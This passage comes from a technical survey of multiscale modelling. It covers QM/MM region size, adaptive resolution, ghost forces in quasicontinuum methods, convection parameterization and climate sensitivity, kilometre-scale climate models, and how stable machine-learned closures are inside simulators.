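One remedy is to enlarge the quantum region, which moves the cut farther from the reaction. *How Large Should the QM Region Be in QM/MM Calculations?* (Kulik, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) did this for an enzyme that transfers a methyl group to molecules such as dopamine. The smallest region had 64 atoms, just the reactants and a magnesium ion, and the largest had 940, nearly a third of the protein.

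The energy barrier fell from 24 to 16 kilocalories per mole (from 100 to 67 kilojoules) before levelling off when the quantum region reached about 500 to 600 atoms. At 300 kelvin, this drop multiplies the predicted reaction rate by roughly 700,000. The energy released by the reaction changed even more, by about 20 kilocalories per mole. Typical studies at the time used quantum regions of only tens of atoms.

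The 64-atom region cuts no bonds, so link atoms can't explain its error. Kulik and colleagues attribute it to electrons moving between the reactants and the protein, which a force field with fixed charges cannot represent. The smallest region had to keep a total charge of exactly +2, while in the larger ones negative charge flowed in from the protein. To find the amino acids that matter, they removed the reactants from the largest model and recorded which amino acids changed charge. A 296-atom region built from 16 of these closely reproduced the largest calculation, though it left out one amino acid next to the reactants that a chemist would probably have included.

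Berta, Csóka and colleagues (2026), in *Systematically Improvable and Locality Accelerated Enzymatic Reactivity Modeling*, found much the same for RAS, a signalling protein that splits the molecule GTP. They needed more than 430 atoms to bring the energies within 1 kilocalorie per mole of their final values when they chose atoms by distance, but only 372 when they gave priority to charged groups. The reaction has two steps with nearly equal barriers, so using too small a region could make the wrong step look like the slow one.

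*Are QM/MM models systematically improvable?* regards this sensitivity as a symptom of a mismatch between the force field and the quantum method. If the two were equally good, the choice of region wouldn't matter. Changing the region is therefore a useful test of the join, but it can miss other sources of variation. In Sun and Ryde's calculations, the reaction energy changed by only 6 kilojoules per mole between regions of about 1,400 and 1,900 atoms, once they had neutralized charged groups on the protein's surface. But different random placements of the surrounding water changed the energies by 18 to 57 kilojoules per mole.

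### Letting molecules change level during a run

In a liquid, molecules drift across any boundary. *Adaptive resolution* represents a molecule by its atoms inside a chosen region and by a single bead outside, with a layer in between where the two models blend. A weight $w$ falls smoothly from 1 to 0 across this layer. Wang and Agarwal (2014), in *Adaptive Resolution Simulation in Equilibrium and Beyond*, compare two versions. One blends the forces between molecules $i$ and $j$, and the other blends their energies:

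$$F_{ij} = w_iw_jF_{ij}^{\text{atom}} + (1-w_iw_j)F_{ij}^{\text{bead}}, \qquad V_{ij} = w_iw_jV_{ij}^{\text{atom}} + (1-w_iw_j)V_{ij}^{\text{bead}}.$$

Neither version conserves both energy and momentum. Suppose that separating two molecules takes 5 units of energy in the atomistic model and 3 in the bead model. If the molecules are separated in the bead region, moved one at a time into the atomistic region and allowed to rejoin there, the separation takes 3 units and the rejoining releases 5. If the simulation blends forces, the two molecules always exert equal and opposite forces on each other, so moving the pair back takes no energy and each round trip creates 2 units.

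Blending energies removes this surplus. The pair's energy now rises from −5 to −3 as it leaves the atomistic region, so a force pulls the pair back. But no other molecule receives an equal and opposite force, so the simulation no longer conserves momentum.

*Adaptive Resolution Molecular Dynamics Simulation* explains that simulations with blended forces need a thermostat, an algorithm that removes surplus heat. They also need an extra force in the layer to keep the density uniform. Wang and Agarwal show that, under certain conditions, both versions approximately reproduce the equilibrium statistics of the atomistic region. They knew of no theory for how accurately either version reproduces rates of motion.

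### Machine-learned and classical forces in one crystal

*Some fundamental problems for an energy conserving adaptive resolution molecular dynamics scheme* (2007) argued that blending energies with a switching function could work only in trivial cases. Immel, Drautz and Sutmann (2025), in *Conservative adaptive-precision interatomic potentials*, have since built a blend for solids that conserves both energy and momentum. They joined an accurate machine-learned potential for tungsten, called ACE, to a fast classical one, called EAM. The energy of atom $i$ is

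$$E_i = \lambda_iE_i^{\text{fast}} + (1-\lambda_i)E_i^{\text{precise}},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is 1 in undisturbed crystal and 0 near defects and surfaces. It depends only on the distances between atoms, not on their positions in the simulation box. Shifting the whole crystal therefore changes nothing, and the forces on all the atoms add up to zero. In a test with 20,100 atoms, the simulation conserved momentum within numerical precision and energy within the limits of the time step, while blending the forces violated both laws and heated the crystal.

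Where the two potentials give different energies, a change in $\lambda$ still adds an artificial force that neither potential contains. Immel and colleagues keep this force away from the important atoms by averaging the measure of disorder over neighbours within 16 ångströms. As a result, the precise potential covers nine layers of atoms at a surface where only two are disturbed. If few atoms need the precise potential, the simulation can still run 10 to 100 times faster than one that uses ACE throughout. The tests measure agreement with ACE, so they don't show whether ACE describes tungsten accurately.

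### Ghost forces between atoms and a continuum

Neighbouring atoms in a crystal move almost together far from a crack, so simulating each one there is wasteful, even with a fast potential. The *quasicontinuum method* keeps every atom near the crack and divides the rest of the crystal into finite elements. It calculates each element's energy from the same potential, assuming that the crystal inside stretches uniformly.

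An example is a long chain of equally spaced atoms, each bonded to its first and second neighbours. The tension in a second-neighbour bond is $p$. In the real chain, the pulls on each atom from both sides are equal, so there is no net force. We can simulate this chain by treating atoms 1 to 4 individually and atoms 5 to 8 as a continuum, with the chain continuing in both directions.

Each atom contributes half the energy of each of its bonds. The continuum has no second-neighbour bonds. It calculates their energy as if each were twice the length of the gap between adjacent atoms, which gives every gap a tension of $2p$. At the join, the bonds from 3 to 5 and from 4 to 6 have only their atomistic half, with tension $p/2$. The gap between 4 and 5 has only its continuum half, with tension $p$. First-neighbour bonds cancel. Counting pulls to the right as positive gives:

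| Atom | Second-neighbour bonds | Continuum gaps | Net force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $-p + p/2$ | 0 | $-p/2$ |
| 4 | $-p + p/2$ | $+p$ | $+p/2$ |
| 5 | $-p/2$ | $-p + 2p$ | $+p/2$ |
| 6 | $-p/2$ | $-2p + 2p$ | $-p/2$ |

These are *ghost forces*. The *patch test* detects them by checking whether every atom in a uniformly stretched crystal has zero net force. The original quasicontinuum method fails this test even though its total energy is exactly right for any uniform stretch (Dobson and Luskin, 2008, *An Analysis of the Effect of Ghost Force Oscillation on Quasicontinuum Error*), so checking the energy alone would miss the fault.

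The four forces add up to zero, so their distant effects nearly cancel. Let $h$ be the atomic spacing divided by the size of the sample. Dobson and Luskin proved for a linearized chain that the error in the atoms' positions is at most a constant times $h$. The error in strain at the join doesn't shrink with $h$, but it decays exponentially into the atomistic region until only an error of order $h$ remains. On the continuum side, it falls to order $h$ within two atoms.

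Their formula gives the rate of decay. In an unstretched chain with Lennard-Jones forces, a standard simple model, the decaying part shrinks about 230-fold per atom. Stretching weakens the first-neighbour bonds, which slows the decay. When their stiffness is six times the magnitude of the second-neighbour stiffness, which is negative, the decaying part shrinks 3.7-fold per atom, or about 500,000-fold over ten atoms.

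Energy-based remedies change how the energy is counted near the join. The *quasi-nonlocal* method removes ghost forces for second-neighbour bonds, and its largest strain error is of order $h$. However, *Energy-based ghost force removing techniques for the quasicontinuum method* (2009) found that with third-neighbour bonds the method's error didn't vanish as the atomistic region grew. A more general *reconstruction* method can in theory remove all ghost forces, but *Stability, Instability, and Error of the Force-based Quasicontinuum Approximation* (2009) reported that explicit versions existed only for flat interfaces.

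The *force-based* method instead calculates the force on each atom as if the whole crystal followed that atom's own model. The force on atoms 3 and 4 is $-p + p = 0$, and the force on atoms 5 and 6 is $-2p + 2p = 0$. The method passes the patch test for an interface of any shape, and in one dimension its strain error is of order $h^2$ for smooth deformations. But its forces don't come from any energy function, so it has the same defect as blended forces in a liquid.

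### RAS proteins and the return to atomic detail

Models can also exchange whole states instead of meeting at a boundary in space. The MuMMI software does this for RAS, a protein that is mutated in about a third of human cancers diagnosed in the United States. *Machine Learning-Driven Multiscale MD Workflows* (Pottier, Georgouli and colleagues, 2025) reports that one graphics processor simulates about 14 nanoseconds a day for a system of 1.5 million atoms, and barely a microsecond a day if beads replace groups of atoms. Large changes in a protein's shape take microseconds to milliseconds. At these speeds, simulating one millisecond would take almost 200 years with atoms and nearly three years with beads.

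MuMMI therefore runs thousands of shorter simulations. In its current form, it looks for a path between two known shapes of RAS bound to its partner protein RAF. A neural network, trained on simulations of both shapes, generates coarse-grained structures in between. The software briefly minimizes the energy of each structure and discards those whose energy stays too high. It adds a membrane, water and salt to the rest, lets them settle and simulates them. The results guide the choice of the next structures. The energy check removes impossible shapes, but it doesn't show how often the remaining ones occur in a cell.

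Going from beads back to atoms raises the same problem as lifting in the equation-free approach, because many atomic arrangements $r$ match one bead arrangement $R$. The correct answer is a probability distribution, $p(r\mid R)$. Hummerich, Bereau and Köthe (2025), in *Split-Flows*, trained a neural network to turn bead positions and random numbers into atomic positions, so that different random numbers give different reconstructions. They also measure the information that the beads leave out by comparing the correct distribution with a uniform guess $u$:

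$$I = \Big\langle \ln\frac{p(r\mid R)}{u(r\mid R)}\Big\rangle.$$

If 1,000 atomic arrangements match the beads and all are equally likely, $I$ is zero, and picking one at random works as well as any other way of reconstructing the atoms. If only one of them ever occurs, $I$ is $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9, and a random pick is almost always wrong.

Griffié, Shashkova and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Protein Dynamics Beyond Structure Prediction* that coupling atomistic and coarse-grained models in a thermodynamically consistent way is still difficult.

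### Which errors spread beyond the join

Ghost forces cause the largest errors near the interface, but the errors don't always decay exponentially with distance from it. *Ghost Force Influence of a Quasicontinuum Method in Two Dimension* (2012) proves a bound on the displacement error in two dimensions that falls roughly as one over the distance from the interface. The bound is also proportional to the atomic spacing, so the error is small despite the slower decay.

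The joined model is more worrying for a crystal close to breaking. Dobson and Luskin's proof that the model has a stable solution requires first-neighbour bonds to be more than five times as stiff as second-neighbour bonds, but the fully atomistic chain is stable down to a factor of four. Simulations of fracture have to pass through the range between four and five, where the proof doesn't guarantee that the joined model has a stable solution even though the atomistic chain does.

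Errors from a quantum boundary can also fade quickly over the first few ångströms. *The adaptive buffered force QM/MM method in the CP2K and AMBER software* studied a phosphate reaction in water, where adding a quantum buffer of 3 to 3.5 ångströms around the reacting ions cut the force errors on two key oxygen atoms from 15–20 to 5–6 kilocalories per mole per ångström. But electric charges act over longer distances. In the coronavirus enzyme, much of the remaining variation in Sun and Ryde's larger calculations came from four charged groups more than 6 ångströms outside the original quantum region.

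When the join creates energy, the surplus heat spreads through the whole simulation, even far from the join. A thermostat strong enough to remove the heat can also change how the molecules move. Rebuilding atomic states with the wrong probabilities biases every average that depends on them. Enlarging the fine region fixes neither problem, so the method itself has to prevent them, as Immel and colleagues' blend does for energy and momentum.

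## Clouds and convection in climate models

Climate models need closures for clouds as well as for turbulence, and the cloud closures cause much of the disagreement about how much the planet will warm. Climate scientists call such a closure a *parameterization*, or a scheme. Most current global models have grid cells 50 to 100 kilometres wide (Saint-Martin, Geoffroy and Dayon, 2026, *Global kilometer-scale climate simulations*). The rising air in a thunderstorm, its *updraught*, is usually one to a few kilometres across, and a cloud droplet is about a fiftieth of a millimetre across. One cell can contain many storms, but the model stores only a single temperature, humidity and wind for the cell at each height.

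The model can't ignore the storms, because they carry heat and water upwards, and their clouds reflect sunlight and trap heat.

### How a mass-flux scheme works

Most schemes for *convection*, the overturning of air that is warm below and cold above, treat storms as a set of plumes. *A new modelling framework for statistical cumulus dynamics* (2011) defines the *mass flux* of plume $i$ as

$$M_i = \rho\,\sigma_i\,w_i,$$

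where $\rho$ is the density of the air, $\sigma_i$ is the fraction of the cell that the plume covers, and $w_i$ is its upward speed. Many schemes replace all the plumes with one average plume. At each time step, they go through roughly the following stages.

The *trigger* determines whether convection occurs. The scheme lifts an imaginary parcel of air from near the ground and calculates how far it would rise. In the French model ARP-GEM, deep convection starts only if the cloud would span at least 300 hectopascals of pressure, which is 3 to 4 kilometres in the lower atmosphere.

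The scheme then models the updraught from the cloud's base to its top. Rising air expands and cools, water vapour condenses, and the released heat keeps the air warmer than its surroundings, so it continues to rise.

On the way up, the plume mixes with drier air. It draws in surrounding air at a rate $\epsilon$ per metre (*entrainment*) and loses its own at a rate $\delta$ (*detrainment*), so

$$\frac{dM}{dz} = (\epsilon - \delta)M, \qquad \frac{d\chi_u}{dz} = -\epsilon\,(\chi_u - \chi_e),$$

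where $\chi$ is a quantity that mixing alone changes, $\chi_u$ is its value in the updraught and $\chi_e$ its value outside. In uniform surroundings, with $\epsilon$ at 0.1 per kilometre, 37 percent of the initial difference survives a climb of 10 kilometres. At 0.3 per kilometre only 5 percent survives, and a real plume would probably have stopped rising much earlier.

Next, the scheme turns part of the condensed water into rain. Some of the rain evaporates as it falls, which cools the air and drives downdraughts.

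These stages determine what each kilogram of rising air does, but not how many kilograms rise. That is the job of the closure. The Zhang-McFarlane scheme, one of those that *Recent progress and review of issues related to Physics Dynamics Coupling* (2016) covers, uses the convective available potential energy (CAPE), the energy that buoyancy would give each kilogram of rising air. It sets the mass flux at cloud base to

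$$M_b = \frac{\text{CAPE}}{\tau F},$$

where $F$ is the CAPE that each unit of mass flux removes and $\tau$ is the time convection takes to use it up. As an invented example, suppose CAPE is 1,000 joules per kilogram, $\tau$ is two hours, and each kilogram rising through a square metre of cloud base removes 5 joules per kilogram. The mass flux is then 100 kilograms per square metre per hour.

### Quasi-equilibrium and the grey zone

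This kind of closure relies on *quasi-equilibrium*, the assumption that storms remove instability about as fast as sunshine, radiative cooling and large-scale winds create it. If those processes create CAPE at a rate $G$, then

$$\frac{d\,\text{CAPE}}{dt} = G - F M_b \approx 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad M_b \approx \frac{G}{F}.$$

The large-scale weather then determines the total strength of the storms. This works only if the weather changes slowly compared with $\tau$ and each cell contains many storms.

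In the example, an updraught covering one square kilometre and rising at 2 metres per second carries about 7 billion kilograms of air an hour. A cell 100 kilometres wide needs about 139 of them. If they form independently, their number varies by only about 8 percent, so the average describes it well. A cell 10 kilometres wide needs an average of 1.4 updraughts, and the number varies by 85 percent. When cells are 2.5 kilometres wide, the scheme puts 9 percent of an updraught in every cell, while in the real atmosphere about one cell in 12 has a whole updraught and the others have none.

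Modelers call this range of grid sizes the *grey zone*. Storms there are too large for the statistics to work but too small for the grid to simulate properly. *Two-fluid single-column modelling of Rayleigh-Bénard convection* (2021) notes that a second common assumption, that updraughts cover only a small part of the cell, also fails there. The model's own winds also start to produce storms, so the scheme may count the same storm twice.

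One remedy multiplies the convection scheme's mass flux by $(1-\sigma)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the fraction of the cell under convective cloud. This barely changes the result when $\sigma$ is 1 percent and almost switches the scheme off when it is 90 percent. Geoffroy and Saint-Martin (2025), in *Global Kilometer-Scale Simulations with ARP-GEM2*, instead increase entrainment as the grid gets finer, which leaves only the shallower clouds to the scheme. They also point out that the smallest motion a model resolves is 4 to 10 times its grid spacing. For a 2.6-kilometre grid, that is about 10 to 26 kilometres, which is wider than most updraughts.

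### Clouds and the spread in climate sensitivity

*Climate sensitivity* is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. If the doubling traps an extra $F_{2\times}$ watts per square metre, and each degree of warming changes the planet's energy balance by $\lambda$ watts per square metre, then

$$\text{sensitivity} = -\frac{F_{2\times}}{\lambda}.$$

$\lambda$ is negative because a warmer planet loses more heat. If warming thins the low clouds that reflect sunlight, $\lambda$ moves closer to zero. With $F_{2\times} = 4$, changing $\lambda$ from −1.2 to −1.0 raises the sensitivity from 3.3 to 4.0 degrees, and a further change to −0.8 raises it to 5.0.

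Modelling centres compare their models by all running the same experiments in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models* (Zelinka, Myers and colleagues, 2020) compares the project's fifth and sixth rounds.

| | CMIP5 | CMIP6 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of sensitivity | 2.1–4.7 °C | 1.8–5.6 °C |
| Average sensitivity | 3.3 °C | 3.9 °C |
| Average low-cloud feedback, in watts per square metre per degree | 0.09 | 0.21 |

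As the models became more elaborate, their warming predictions spread further apart. The increase in the spread is statistically significant, but the increase in the average isn't. Zelinka and colleagues attribute about 60 percent of the increase in the average to changes in $\lambda$, which come from clouds, and 20 percent to a stronger effect of carbon dioxide. The main change was in low clouds outside the tropics, which shrink and thin more with warming in the newer models. When the developers of an earlier model corrected the share of liquid water in its cold clouds to match observations, a similar shift appeared and the predicted warming increased.

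The true value could lie outside the range across models, so that range is not an error bound. *The Cloud Feedback Model Intercomparison Project (CFMIP) contribution to CMIP7* (Ceppi, Bodas-Salcedo and colleagues, 2026) reports a shared fault: the models tend to underestimate how strongly the low cloud decks over subtropical oceans respond to warming. The models also fail to reproduce how fast the Earth's energy imbalance has grown since 2000, about 0.5 watts per square metre per decade. Modelling groups were still submitting results for the next round, CMIP7, in November 2026, when EERIE's *All things CMIP7* (2026) covered that work.

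Even a single model can produce a wide range of climate sensitivities. In a *perturbed-parameter experiment*, researchers keep the equations and vary the uncertain numbers in them. The best known is climateprediction.net, which David Stainforth and colleagues described in 2005. They varied six parameters in the cloud and convection schemes of a British model, including the entrainment rate and the speed at which ice falls. Volunteers ran more than 2,000 simulations on home computers. Each simulation covered 15 years of calibration, 15 years at the existing carbon dioxide level and 15 years at double that level. Versions of the model that simulated the present climate about as well as other models of the time had sensitivities ranging from below 2 to above 11 degrees.

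Many of the highest values came from versions with low entrainment. Mark Rodwell and Tim Palmer later found that such versions made poor short-range weather forecasts, so forecast tests could rule out models that had passed a comparison with the average climate. The ice parameter still matters. CMIP (2026) reports a presentation by Masaki Satoh on how the falling speed of cloud particles affects climate sensitivity.

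### Tuning and compensating errors

Developers *tune* a model before using it by adjusting uncertain parameters until it matches important observations, especially of the sunlight the Earth absorbs and the heat it emits. Tuning is necessary because an error of a few watts per square metre in either is as large as the effect of doubling carbon dioxide, but it can hide one error by offsetting it with another.

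In their experiments with ARP-GEM, Geoffroy and Saint-Martin tuned the heat emitted to space mainly through the rate at which cloud ice turns into falling snow. They call this rate highly uncertain. A slower rate leaves more high cloud, which traps more heat. Satellites measured 239.6 watts per square metre of emitted heat in 2007–2009.

| Grid and convection scheme | Entrainment setting (10<sup>-3</sup> per metre) | Ice-to-snow rate (10<sup>-3</sup> per second) | Emitted heat (watts per square metre) |
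|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km, weak mixing | 1.8 | 1.60 | 239.8 |
| 25 km, stronger mixing | 2.6 | 1.25 | 239.8 |
| 2.6 km, stronger mixing | 2.6 | 1.15 | 239.6 |
| 2.6 km, deep scheme off | none | 1.15 | 244.9 |
| 2.6 km, deep scheme off, retuned | none | 0.66 | 240.5 |

The two 25-kilometre versions simulate the same heat emission with different values for the mixing and the ice, so at least one of them must produce the correct amount from incorrect values. Daily rainfall in the tropics distinguishes them, because the version with weak mixing has too many days with about 10 millimetres of rain and too few with more than 30.

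Switching off the deep convection scheme at a grid spacing of 2.6 kilometres raised the emitted heat by 5.3 watts per square metre. Retuning removed 4.4 of those watts and also changed how strongly clouds reflect sunlight, but it did not restore the missing process. Errors that cancel in today's climate may not cancel in a warmer one, because mixing and ice may respond differently to warming.

### Random updraughts and embedded cloud models

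*Stochastic* schemes account for how few storms a small cell contains. They use the closure only for the average number of updraughts and draw the actual number at random. With an average of 1.4, a quarter of the cells get none and about a sixth get three or more. This restores realistic variation, but any bias in the closure's average remains.

*Multi-fluid* models instead treat updraughts and the surrounding air as separate fluids that share a grid cell, each with its own equations of motion. They therefore don't need to assume quasi-equilibrium or a small updraught fraction, but they still need a closure for the exchange of air between the fluids. Other researchers train neural networks to replace the convection scheme.

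*Superparameterization*, which Wojciech Grabowski and Piotr Smolarkiewicz introduced in 1999, puts a small cloud model in every grid cell. The large model supplies the temperature, humidity and wind, and the small one returns the average heating and drying, much as a composite cell returns its stress in FE2. The small model is usually a vertical slice of a few dozen columns, each 1 to 4 kilometres wide. In a grid cell 200 kilometres wide, a slice of 32 columns replaces the 2,500 columns, each 4 kilometres wide, that would be needed to cover the whole cell.

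Even so, a superparameterized model typically needs about a hundred times as much computation as a conventional one. The slice usually has periodic edges, so a storm that leaves on one side comes back on the other and can't travel into the next cell. The columns are also far too wide to resolve low clouds.

### Global models at kilometre scale

The most direct alternative is to cover the whole planet with a fine grid. In *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution*, Klocke, Frauen and colleagues (2025) ran the German-Swiss model ICON with an atmosphere, ocean, land and carbon cycle. *nextGEMS* (2025) describes longer coupled runs on a coarser grid. In *From single storms to large-scale waves*, Prein, Pothapakula and colleagues (2026) used ICON without an interactive ocean and with the convection schemes switched off. Saint-Martin and colleagues simulated more than a century with ARP-GEM.

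| Run | Atmospheric grid | Interactive ocean | Time simulated | Simulated days per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klocke and colleagues | 1.25 km | yes | 3 hours, as a speed test | 146, on 20,480 processors |
| Prein and colleagues | 2.5 km | no | 4 years | about 90, on 960 processors |
| Saint-Martin and colleagues | 2.6 km | no | 124 years | 200, on 14,080 processor cores |
| *nextGEMS* | 10 km | yes | 30 years | about 500 |

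The French run used only about 2 percent of the yearly computing budget of Météo-France, the national weather service. Its average errors are smaller than those of most CMIP6 models. That comparison somewhat favors the run, because its sea surface temperatures came from another model, NorESM, which Saint-Martin and colleagues chose partly because it gave the best results in coarser tests. Those temperatures also largely determine the global warming in the run, so it gives no independent estimate of climate sensitivity.

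Prein and colleagues' simulation produced realistic hourly downpours and a single tropical rain belt, where many models wrongly produce two. Other versions of ICON had this fault even on kilometre-scale grids, and their developers removed it by more tuning, raising the minimum wind speed near the surface from 1 to 4 metres per second. Prein and colleagues' run still made continental summers too warm and dry, and its large, long-lived storm clusters were too rare and too small. Its average rainfall at each latitude agreed very well with observations, but partly because errors cancelled, and the typical error at individual locations was 41 percent.

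Adding an ocean creates further problems. *Evaluating local climate in global storm-resolving models with the Köppen-Geiger classification* (2026) compared two coupled models by the climate zones they produce, such as rainforest and desert. The differences between the models were larger than the change in climate over the 30 simulated years.

### Finer grids or better schemes

Klocke and colleagues argue that resolving storms changes a model qualitatively. Afternoon thunderstorms then arise from the physics of heated land, and their rain can affect vegetation and the carbon it stores. They add that coarse models need so many interacting schemes that developers struggle to test each separately. Saint-Martin and colleagues emphasize mountains, coasts and small islands, which coarse grids miss.

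A finer grid doesn't improve everything. In Geoffroy and Saint-Martin's tests, errors in the pattern of average rainfall grew slightly as the grid became finer. With a 2.6-kilometre grid, daily rainfall was most realistic with the deep convection scheme off, while the average state of the atmosphere was better with it on.

A finer grid also leaves less computing time for repeated runs. *Scaling Storm-Resolving Atmospheric AI Simulation to the Entire Planet* (2026) notes that modelers need large sets of simulations to calibrate uncertain parameters and to separate climate change from natural variation. At the speed Klocke and colleagues reached, 2,000 simulations of 45 years each, about the size of the climateprediction.net ensemble, would take more than 600 years using most of one of the world's largest supercomputers.

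Finer grids are already worth the effort for simulating local rainfall and storms. The case for using them to estimate climate sensitivity is much weaker, because low clouds cause much of the spread in estimates and kilometre-scale models still parameterize them. Resolving the eddies in these clouds takes a grid of tens of metres. The computation ARP-GEM requires grows with the cube of the horizontal resolution, so going from 2.6 kilometres to 26 metres would take about a million times as much, even without more vertical levels. For now, the more promising way to narrow the spread is to improve low-cloud schemes and test them against observations and small-area simulations that resolve the eddies.

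## Machine-learned components inside physical simulators

A neural network can imitate a detailed cloud simulation with far less computation, so climate modelers now train networks to replace cloud and convection schemes. Engineers and chemists also train networks to imitate their own fine-scale models.

Suppose a simulator advances its state by one time step with $u_{n+1} = S(u_n)$. A *surrogate* replaces $S$, or a part of it that solves known equations, such as the composite cell in FE2. A *learned closure* keeps $S$ and supplies a term that was missing, such as the heating from unresolved storms. A *learned correction* also keeps $S$, but adds a term trained on the difference between the simulator's result and a better one:

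$$u_{n+1} = S(u_n) + c(u_n).$$

The correction $c$ compensates for every kind of error together, including errors from the coarse grid, so it may stop working if someone changes the grid or another scheme in the simulator. The categories can overlap. For example, a network that imitates the small cloud model inside a superparameterized climate model is both a surrogate for the cloud model and a closure for the climate model.

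### Accurate offline, unstable online

An *offline* test feeds the network stored states and compares its output with stored answers. An *online* test runs the network inside the simulator, where each output changes the next input.

An invented example shows why the results can differ. Suppose that humidity and temperature, in suitable units, almost always rise and fall together, and let $D$ be the gap between them. In the real system, $D$ changes at a rate of $-D$, so any gap closes. In the training data $D$ never exceeds 0.001, so a network that predicts a rate of $+D$ is wrong by at most 0.002, which would go unnoticed if typical rates of change are about 1. Online, however, a gap of 0.001 now grows exponentially and passes 1 after about seven units of time. By then the simulator is far outside the training data, where the network's output is arbitrary.

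Structural models have the same feedback. In *FEA solver integration of a composite World Model*, El Said and Sobey (2026) built a surrogate for damaged composites using a "world model", which here means a network with an encoder, a memory and a predictor. They explain that a small error in the predicted stress upsets the balance of forces in the structure, so the solver imposes slightly wrong strains at the next step, which cause further errors in the stress.

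The first hybrid climate models, from about 2018, often became unstable even on an *aquaplanet*, an imaginary Earth covered entirely by ocean. Random forests were more stable than neural networks because they average stored training outputs and so can't produce values outside the range of those outputs. *Stable Machine-Learning Parameterization of Subgrid Processes in a Comprehensive Atmospheric Model* (2024) describes an earlier model with real continents that stayed stable for five months, but only because the original cloud model kept running alongside it to supply the cloud water. The paper's network predicted cloud water itself, and its runs were stable for five years.

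In *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) measured how a network's offline skill relates to the simulation's survival. Their network replaces the ICON model's scheme for cloud droplets, ice, rain and snow. They trained it on 12 days of a global simulation with a 5-kilometre grid and ran it on an 80-kilometre grid. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the stored answers that the network reproduces.

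| Training samples | Network parameters | Offline $R^2$ | Time until the run failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 340,000 | 0.67 | 5 days |
| 20 million | 7,000 | 0.68 | 2 months |
| 20 million | 87,000 | 0.71 | 2 years |
| 5 million | 340,000 | 0.72 | 1.3 years |
| 10 million | 340,000 | 0.73 | 6 years |
| 20 million | 340,000 | 0.74 | no failure in 10 years |

Sarauer and colleagues conclude that offline skill is not a good measure of stability. The table supports a milder claim, since the rankings by offline skill and by stability nearly agree. But a difference of 0.07 in $R^2$ separates a run of five days from one of a decade, and nobody could have predicted from the scores how long the runs would last. The paper's stronger evidence is that runs crashed within days unless a rule stopped the amount of water from becoming negative. The network broke this rule only rarely, so the violations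 hardly affect an offline score.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to train the network inside the simulator. Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues did this with NeuralGCM (*Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, 2023). A conventional solver computes the large-scale winds, and a neural network supplies the effects of clouds, radiation and other unresolved processes in each column of air. The team made the solver differentiable. During training, they ran the whole model forward, compared the forecast with a record of past weather, and traced the error back through hundreds of time steps to adjust the network. The network therefore trained on states that its own errors had altered. Training began with 6-hour forecasts, because an untrained network is too inaccurate for longer ones, and progressed to forecasts of as much as 5 days. This method requires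 a differentiable solver, which most existing climate models don't have.

El Said and Sobey use a simpler version. They train the network first on true stress histories and then on its own predictions. Compared with experiments on laminates, some with wrinkles, their predictions had errors of 0.4 to 4.8 percent.

Building in physical laws also helps, but a poorly chosen constraint can introduce errors. When Sarauer and colleagues forced their network to conserve water exactly in every grid cell, the run was stable but put clouds at the wrong heights. The original scheme conserves water only over a whole column, because rain falls from one cell to the next. They dropped the per-cell constraint and kept two others, which prevent negative amounts of water and limit rates of change to the range in the training data. These two typically acted on fewer than 0.1 percent of grid points per step.

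In *Beyond the Training Data*, Heuer, Beucler and colleagues (2025) instead penalized violations of conservation laws during training. A moderate penalty left the offline $R^2$ at about 0.89, and a heavy one lowered it to 0.63. They also added random noise to the inputs so that the network trained on slightly wrong states. They raised the noise as far as they could without lowering $R^2$ by more than 0.2, which is a large loss of offline accuracy to accept for stability.

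A network can also receive past states along with the present one, which makes it a learned version of the Mori-Zwanzig memory term. Freitas, de Wit and colleagues (2026), in *Learning turbulent transport via Mori–Zwanzig graph neural networks*, predicted the motion of particles in turbulence. Without memory, their model strongly underestimated how often particles undergo extreme accelerations. With five past states, it closely matched the full simulation, although they had not trained it on those statistics.

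Including memory can require a lot of computation. Williams, Qadeer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-informed traditional and generative Mori-Zwanzig—reduced models for multiscale systems*, calculated a memory term for a simple one-dimensional flow equation. The term cut the average error from 6.6 to 2.9 percent but typically needed time steps 100 times smaller. Memory also gives a network's errors another way to affect its later inputs. Wei, Qadeer and Stinis (2026), in *Mamba-Assisted Non-Markovian Closure for Reduced-Order Modeling*, train their closure on true histories in most of their tests, but in use it receives a history that it helped to produce. For a chaotic test system, they trained it on the combined model's own multi-step predictions instead.

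The last remedy is to add randomness, because many different storms can occur under the same large-scale conditions and a network that predicts only their average gives results that are too smooth. One version of NeuralGCM takes random fields as extra inputs and is trained to produce forecasts that are both accurate and realistically varied. For forecasts up to 15 days ahead, it had lower errors than the leading European ensemble for almost all variables. Ilersich and Nair (2025), in *Learning Stochastic Multiscale Models*, go further by keeping a compressed, randomly evolving version of the unresolved state. In their tests, this approach predicted better than models with only a coarse state at the same resolution.

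### The ClimSim tests

ClimSim is a public dataset from a superparameterized climate model. It pairs the state of each coarse column with the heating, moistening and other effects that the embedded cloud model computed there. In 2024 about 700 teams competed to predict these effects from the column's state, with $50,000 in prizes, and hundreds of them beat the best earlier network in offline tests.

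Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Crowdsourcing the Frontier*, then tested whether the winning ideas worked online. They trained five network designs from the winners and one from earlier work in five ways each, using three random starting points each time, and ran all 90 networks inside the climate model. Once every design had the same inputs and training settings, most of the winners' offline advantage disappeared.

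Most of the runs were stable for four or five years, which Lin and colleagues rightly consider a milestone. Adding inputs, including past states and large-scale forcing, improved every design's offline score, but the online results were mixed. The Squeezeformer, which had been stable without the extra inputs, crashed within ten simulated days. ConvNeXt, which had drifted badly without them, now had the lowest temperature error of all. In some configurations, the random starting point alone determined whether a run crashed.

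All the designs still produced too little water vapour over the tropics, and their temperature errors had similar patterns, so a better architecture alone is unlikely to remove these errors. The best runs reduced individual errors by 8 to 20 percent from the earlier record, but no single run was best on every measure.

These tests are easier than real climate prediction. The model divides the Earth into 384 columns, each more than 1,000 kilometres wide, and the target is another model rather than the real atmosphere. *ClimSim-Online* (2023) also notes that the data contain no climate change and no interactive ocean.

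### Stable for decades, but not clearly better

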